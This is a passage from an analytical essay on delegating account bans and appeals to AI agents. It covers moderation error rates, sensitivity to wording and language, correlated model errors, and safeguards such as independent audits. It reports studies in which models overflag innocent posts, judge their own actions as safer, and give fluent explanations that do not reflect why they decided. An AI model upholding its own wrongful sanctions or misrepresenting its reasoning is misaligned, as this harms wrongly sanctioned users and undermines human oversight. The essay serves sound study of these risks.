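If the reversals mostly corrected mistakes, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in six months. The figures are equally compatible with 2 percent of bans being wrong, which would be 228,000 bans.

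OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a similar combination of classifiers, reasoning models and human review, with appeals by email or through customer support. The headline counts in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover other matters, such as government requests for data and the 126,597 child-safety reports it filed in the first half of 2026. Its EU complaint figures are in separate spreadsheets. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* cautions that OpenAI records warnings as suspensions and may record several actions against one piece of content. People who only received a warning have little reason to complain, so an appeal rate calculated from these totals would be lower than the rate for real suspensions. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* reports that ChatGPT now also faces the DSA's extra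 duties for the largest services, which should eventually produce more detailed figures.

### Tests against human labels

Controlled tests can measure how often a language model misjudges a case, which company figures cannot. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two researchers labelled each post safe or unsafe, and a third settled disagreements. Four recent models, given Bluesky's written policy, then judged the same posts.

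| Posts (1,000 of each) | Share people judged unsafe | Precision of the four models | Share of unsafe posts they caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 31–55% | 58–67% |
| Similar to posts Bluesky had flagged, but not flagged themselves | 34.6% | 72–80% | 84–88% |
| Already flagged by Bluesky | 83.7% | 87–88% | 96–98% |

The models applied the same policy to both sets of posts. About one in eight of their flags was wrong among posts Bluesky had already flagged, compared with 45 to 69 percent among random posts, largely because violations were rare there. Of the 27 unsafe posts in the random sample, Google's Gemini 3.5 caught about 18, and it wrongly flagged about 15 safe ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 caught about 16 and wrongly flagged about 35. These counts are small, so the exact error shares are uncertain. But an agent that reviews everything people post will clearly get a much larger share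 of its sanctions wrong than one that reviews only posts somebody has already reported.

The remaining 1,000 posts came from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities, and no model flagged any of them. Bluesky's own system was more cautious than the models, making no mistakes in the random sample but catching only 12 percent of the unsafe posts.

More detailed instructions helped, roughly halving the number of posts the models flagged. But a policy cannot supply context missing from a post. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use about themselves with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. No system reliably agreed with these labellers, and all did worst on language Black communities had reclaimed. Giving the models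 explicit definitions changed their explanations more than their decisions. A sanctioned user might therefore receive a fluent explanation that had little influence on the outcome, and an appeal that responds to it could miss the real reason for the decision.

The models in that test were fairly old, and the annotators judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the community, which a platform often doesn't know. Other work has found similar errors, though. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports generally strong accuracy overall, but false positives dominated one of the criteria it tested separately because the models overreacted to surface signals. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, 38 percent of the tweets that models ranked as most hateful were merely offensive. In every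 language, fully automated removal would have either taken down a lot of innocent content or missed much of the hate speech. The rankings were still good enough to help human reviewers decide what to check first.

### Wording, language and set-up

Consistency is one of the main attractions of using a model, but it depends on details that should not matter. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had models read records of AI agents' actions and rule whether the conduct was safe under a written policy. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving the exceptions to the front, and three annotators checked that each new version was equivalent. The researchers also repeated identical prompts to measure how much the verdicts varied by chance.

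Rewording the policy flipped up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond chance variation. On a platform that judged a million cases, tidying up the policy's wording could therefore change tens of thousands of outcomes. The models still broadly followed the rules, since replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped 32 to 71 percent of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction.

Those four models were small and inexpensive, the kind companies tend to use for bulk work. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, showed no additional flips from rewording. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five families of advanced models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. Ten pairs is a very small test, but both results suggest that companies willing to pay for better models would get verdicts that are less sensitive to wording.

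Language can also affect the verdict. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge AI-written answers in English and five other languages. The models were fairly consistent across languages about violence and much less so about advice in regulated fields such as finance. Command-A's safety verdicts on financial and similar advice matched across languages 98.7 percent of the time, but it gave nearly every answer the same verdict, so high agreement was almost guaranteed. Its agreement beyond chance was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

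Models can differ widely in how consistently they answer the same question in different languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put yes-or-no questions from Swiss votes to models in four languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages to 97.9 percent of the questions, while a model from the French company Mistral did so for 50 percent. These were political questions, not enforcement decisions. Translating everything into English first is not a reliable solution, because *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found that machine translation removes context that models need to recognise hateful memes.

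The same model can behave differently depending on how a company sets it up. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) examined agents that respond to challenges in public forums and found that each of four set-up choices could change how often an agent declined to engage. To re-examine a ban a year later, a platform would need to have kept the model and its exact instructions and settings.

### Language models that review appeals

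The best test of a language model on real appeals comes from a large online marketplace. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026) studied seller appeals that a first human reviewer had rejected and a senior reviewer then re-examined. They measured how often a model reached the same decision as the senior reviewer.

A model that could only approve or reject agreed 70.8 percent of the time. Letting it ask for more information raised agreement to 87.5 percent, and a fuller system that also compared each case with past corrections reached 95.8 percent. These percentages match 17, 21 and 23 correct answers out of 24 cases, so the test was probably very small.

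The full system has run on live appeals since January 2026. In its first 136 cases, it agreed with the senior reviewers 132 times. The senior reviewers reinstated 48 of the 136 sellers, or 35 percent, even though a person had already rejected every appeal. The system would have reinstated 47 of those 48 and none of the sellers the reviewers kept blocked. The published counts imply that it would have rejected the remaining seller, wrongly if the senior reviewer was right, and that it asked for more evidence in three cases where the reviewer rejected the appeal.

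This is encouraging, although a decision can match a senior reviewer's and still be wrong. Du and colleagues also found that senior reviewers often overturned decisions because they had done extra checks, such as looking up a supplier or verifying an invoice, rather than because they reasoned better. A second reviewer, human or model, working from the same file as the first would have missed many of those mistakes.

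### When the same model hears the appeal

The marketplace's system reviewed decisions that people had made. A model reviewing its own decisions may be less likely to change them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave each model advice, supposedly from another model, and asked for a final answer. One Google model changed its first answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5 percent when the researchers hid it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models also judge an action as safer when it appears to be their own.

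However, the models in Kumaran's experiment gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. An agent that hears appeals against its own decisions might therefore uphold a wrongful ban when the user adds nothing new, but give in to a rule-breaker who argues forcefully. These were older models answering factual questions, so the size of either effect in a real appeal is uncertain.

A company's published reversal rate can be much lower if the model that issued the bans also reviews the appeals. Suppose a company wrongly bans 1,000 people and all of them appeal, as do 2,000 people who did break the rules. An independent reviewer catches 80 percent of the mistakes. A reviewer using the same model repeats the original mistake in 70 percent of cases and catches 80 percent of the rest. Both reject every appeal from the people who broke the rules. The independent reviewer therefore reverses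 800 of the 3,000 bans, or about 27 percent, while the same-model reviewer reverses 240, or 8 percent.

| | Independent reviewer | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans appealed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Original mistake repeated | 0 | 700 |
| Remaining wrongful bans | 1,000 | 300 |
| Wrongful bans reversed (80% of the remainder) | 800 | 240 |
| Wrongful bans left in place | 200 | 760 |
| Reversal rate, including 2,000 correct bans | 26.7% | 8.0% |

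If the company banned 20,000 people in total, 5 percent of its bans were wrong in both cases. Switching to the same model for appeals would cut the reversal rate by 70 percent without preventing any wrongful bans. If wrongful bans tripled to 3,000, the company would still report only 720 reversals, fewer than the 800 it had before. Running each appeal several times and taking a majority vote would not solve the problem. If every copy of the model repeats the same 700 mistakes, the vote could reverse at most 300 bans.

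The 70 percent is an assumption, but there is evidence that models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge the logical relationship between pairs of sentences and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine models were about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8, so people's mistakes were less alike.

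Kohli's results also give a rough estimate of how often a different model would repeat a mistake. The average error rate, p, was about 0.32, and the average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was about 0.39. If one model is wrong, the chance that another is also wrong is p + φ(1 − p), or about 59 percent, compared with 32 percent if their errors were independent. People disagree about many of Kohli's items, and enforcement cases may be easier. But a second model from another company is only a partial substitute for an independent reviewer, and a model reviewing its own decisions would probably do worse.

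Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make fewer errors, but the errors they do make tend to be more similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, lower than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions.

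Some evidence suggests that having a different model do the second review helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in software, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer. Song worked alone and had incomplete records for some sessions, so the result needs repeating.

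### The case for delegation

An agent could respond to a scam within seconds and to an appeal almost as quickly. Decisions that fast would have spared the reinstated drivers in Seattle most of their lost work. But a fast review is only useful if it catches mistakes, and users of YouTube and Meta already complain of appeals rejected within minutes.

Agents may also treat people more equally than human staff do, since a single model would be unlikely to treat similar claimants as differently as the two Social Security judges did. But variation between human reviewers gives a wrongly sanctioned person another chance, because the next reviewer may understand the rule, whereas a model that consistently misapplies a rule gives everyone the same wrong answer.

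Agents could plausibly make fewer mistakes than staff. Human review is far from perfect, as senior reviewers at the marketplace overturned more than a third of the first reviewers' rejections. Meta says its new tools already make fewer mistakes than its staff, but it has not defined what counts as a mistake. The Bluesky results support using models to examine posts that someone has already flagged. They give much less support for letting models search all posts and impose penalties based on what they find, since about half of the best model's flags on random posts were wrong.

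The strongest argument for letting agents sanction might be that it would spare moderators, whose work can involve watching violence and abuse all day. Agents could handle most of this material. People would still have to see some of it to check the agents and decide difficult appeals, but auditing a few thousand cases exposes far fewer people than reviewing millions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that people must stay involved because models learn from past language, while the meaning of words keeps changing. That is a good reason to have people review new slang and unfamiliar contexts, but not necessarily every scam or copied image.

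### The case against delegation

The most serious objection to letting AI agents impose sanctions is that their errors are correlated. A badly trained moderator affects only their own cases, while a flaw in a model affects every case it decides. The best reply is that a systematic mistake is also easier to fix, because engineers can correct one instruction and re-examine every affected case, whereas retraining thousands of moderators takes months. But the company has to discover the mistake first, which is harder if the same model also decides the appeals.

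Low cost is another concern because it encourages companies to impose more sanctions. In the Bluesky test, judging a post with Gemini 3.5 cost about a cent. At that price, companies can enforce rules they previously ignored, and the number of wrongful sanctions could grow even if a smaller share of sanctions were wrong. The low cost could also protect users by letting companies gather more evidence before each ban. Which effect is larger depends on how companies spend the savings.

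Some penalties cannot be undone. A restored account may have lost its audience, and a driver who sold their car during a suspension doesn't get it back. People impose irreversible penalties too, and a company can program an agent to wait before imposing one, so the danger is greater with an agent only if it can act on many people before anyone notices a problem.

Responsibility may also become unclear. A wrongful ban could result from the policy, the instructions, the model or the way a contractor connected them, and the people responsible for each can blame the others. People accused by Michigan's system spent years suing contractors and officials. The law could hold the company that imposes the sanction responsible, whatever tools it uses. EU law goes some way towards this by requiring human involvement in platform appeals and in decisions to cut off gig workers. But a reviewer who approves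 hundreds of an agent's decisions a day has little real influence over them, as the Amsterdam court suspected of Uber's team in Kraków.

### Conditions for delegating the power to sanction

Appeals corrected only a small part of Michigan's wrongful fraud findings. A company that lets agents impose sanctions should therefore have people check a random sample, including cases nobody appealed, and publish the share of sanctions that were correct for each type of penalty and each major language. The sample can stay small even at a very large scale, because an audit of 2,000 cases is about as precise for Anthropic's 11.4 million bans as for a platform with one million bans. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends continuous auditing because a new model or a reworded policy can change the results.

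Penalties should be scaled to certainty. If a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm as leaving a rule-breaker's account open, a company should be at least 90 percent sure before banning anyone. None of the four models in the Bluesky test reached that precision, even on posts Bluesky had already flagged. They were precise enough to send a post to a human reviewer or perhaps add a warning label. The company should base its certainty on audits of similar cases, not on the model's own confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues had to scale down to match the model's accuracy.

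An agent can block a dangerous account at once but delay irreversible steps such as deleting its data, seizing money or closing linked accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that users banned for breaking its Usage Policy can still log in to export their data, and the appeal form also works through the banned account, unlike some of Meta's appeal links. The waiting period should start only once the company has good reason to think the person has received notice, since many people in Michigan never did. The case for fast review and back pay is the same as for drivers when the block itself stops someone earning a living.

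Appeals should go to an independent reviewer who reaches a decision before seeing the agent's verdict, receives any new evidence from the user and has the authority to reverse the sanction. For severe penalties the reviewer should be a person, which is possible even at Anthropic's volume. Anthropic received about 3,100 appeals per working day in the first half of 2026, and about 100 full-time reviewers could handle them at 15 minutes each. The company can test its reviewers by mixing bans that an audit found to be wrong into the normal queue and counting how many they reverse. It should also include some correct bans, because otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would get a perfect score.

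A successful appeal should trigger a search for other people sanctioned on the same grounds. Meta did not do this for the Colombian police cartoon, and Michigan was slow to act on its judges' rulings. OpenAI appears to have handled a software bug better. According to *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*, a local news article, users it had wrongly suspended should have regained access automatically. Companies should report such restorations separately from successful appeals so that a single fix doesn't look like a sudden change in the reversal rate.

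The search for other cases with the same mistake should compare the evidence, the rule and the version of the model, because Chance and Chang's results suggest that an agent's explanation may not reveal why it made a decision. The search also can't start until at least one appeal succeeds. If the same model decides every appeal and always repeats a particular mistake, no appeal against that mistake succeeds, and the company never learns that it should look for other cases.
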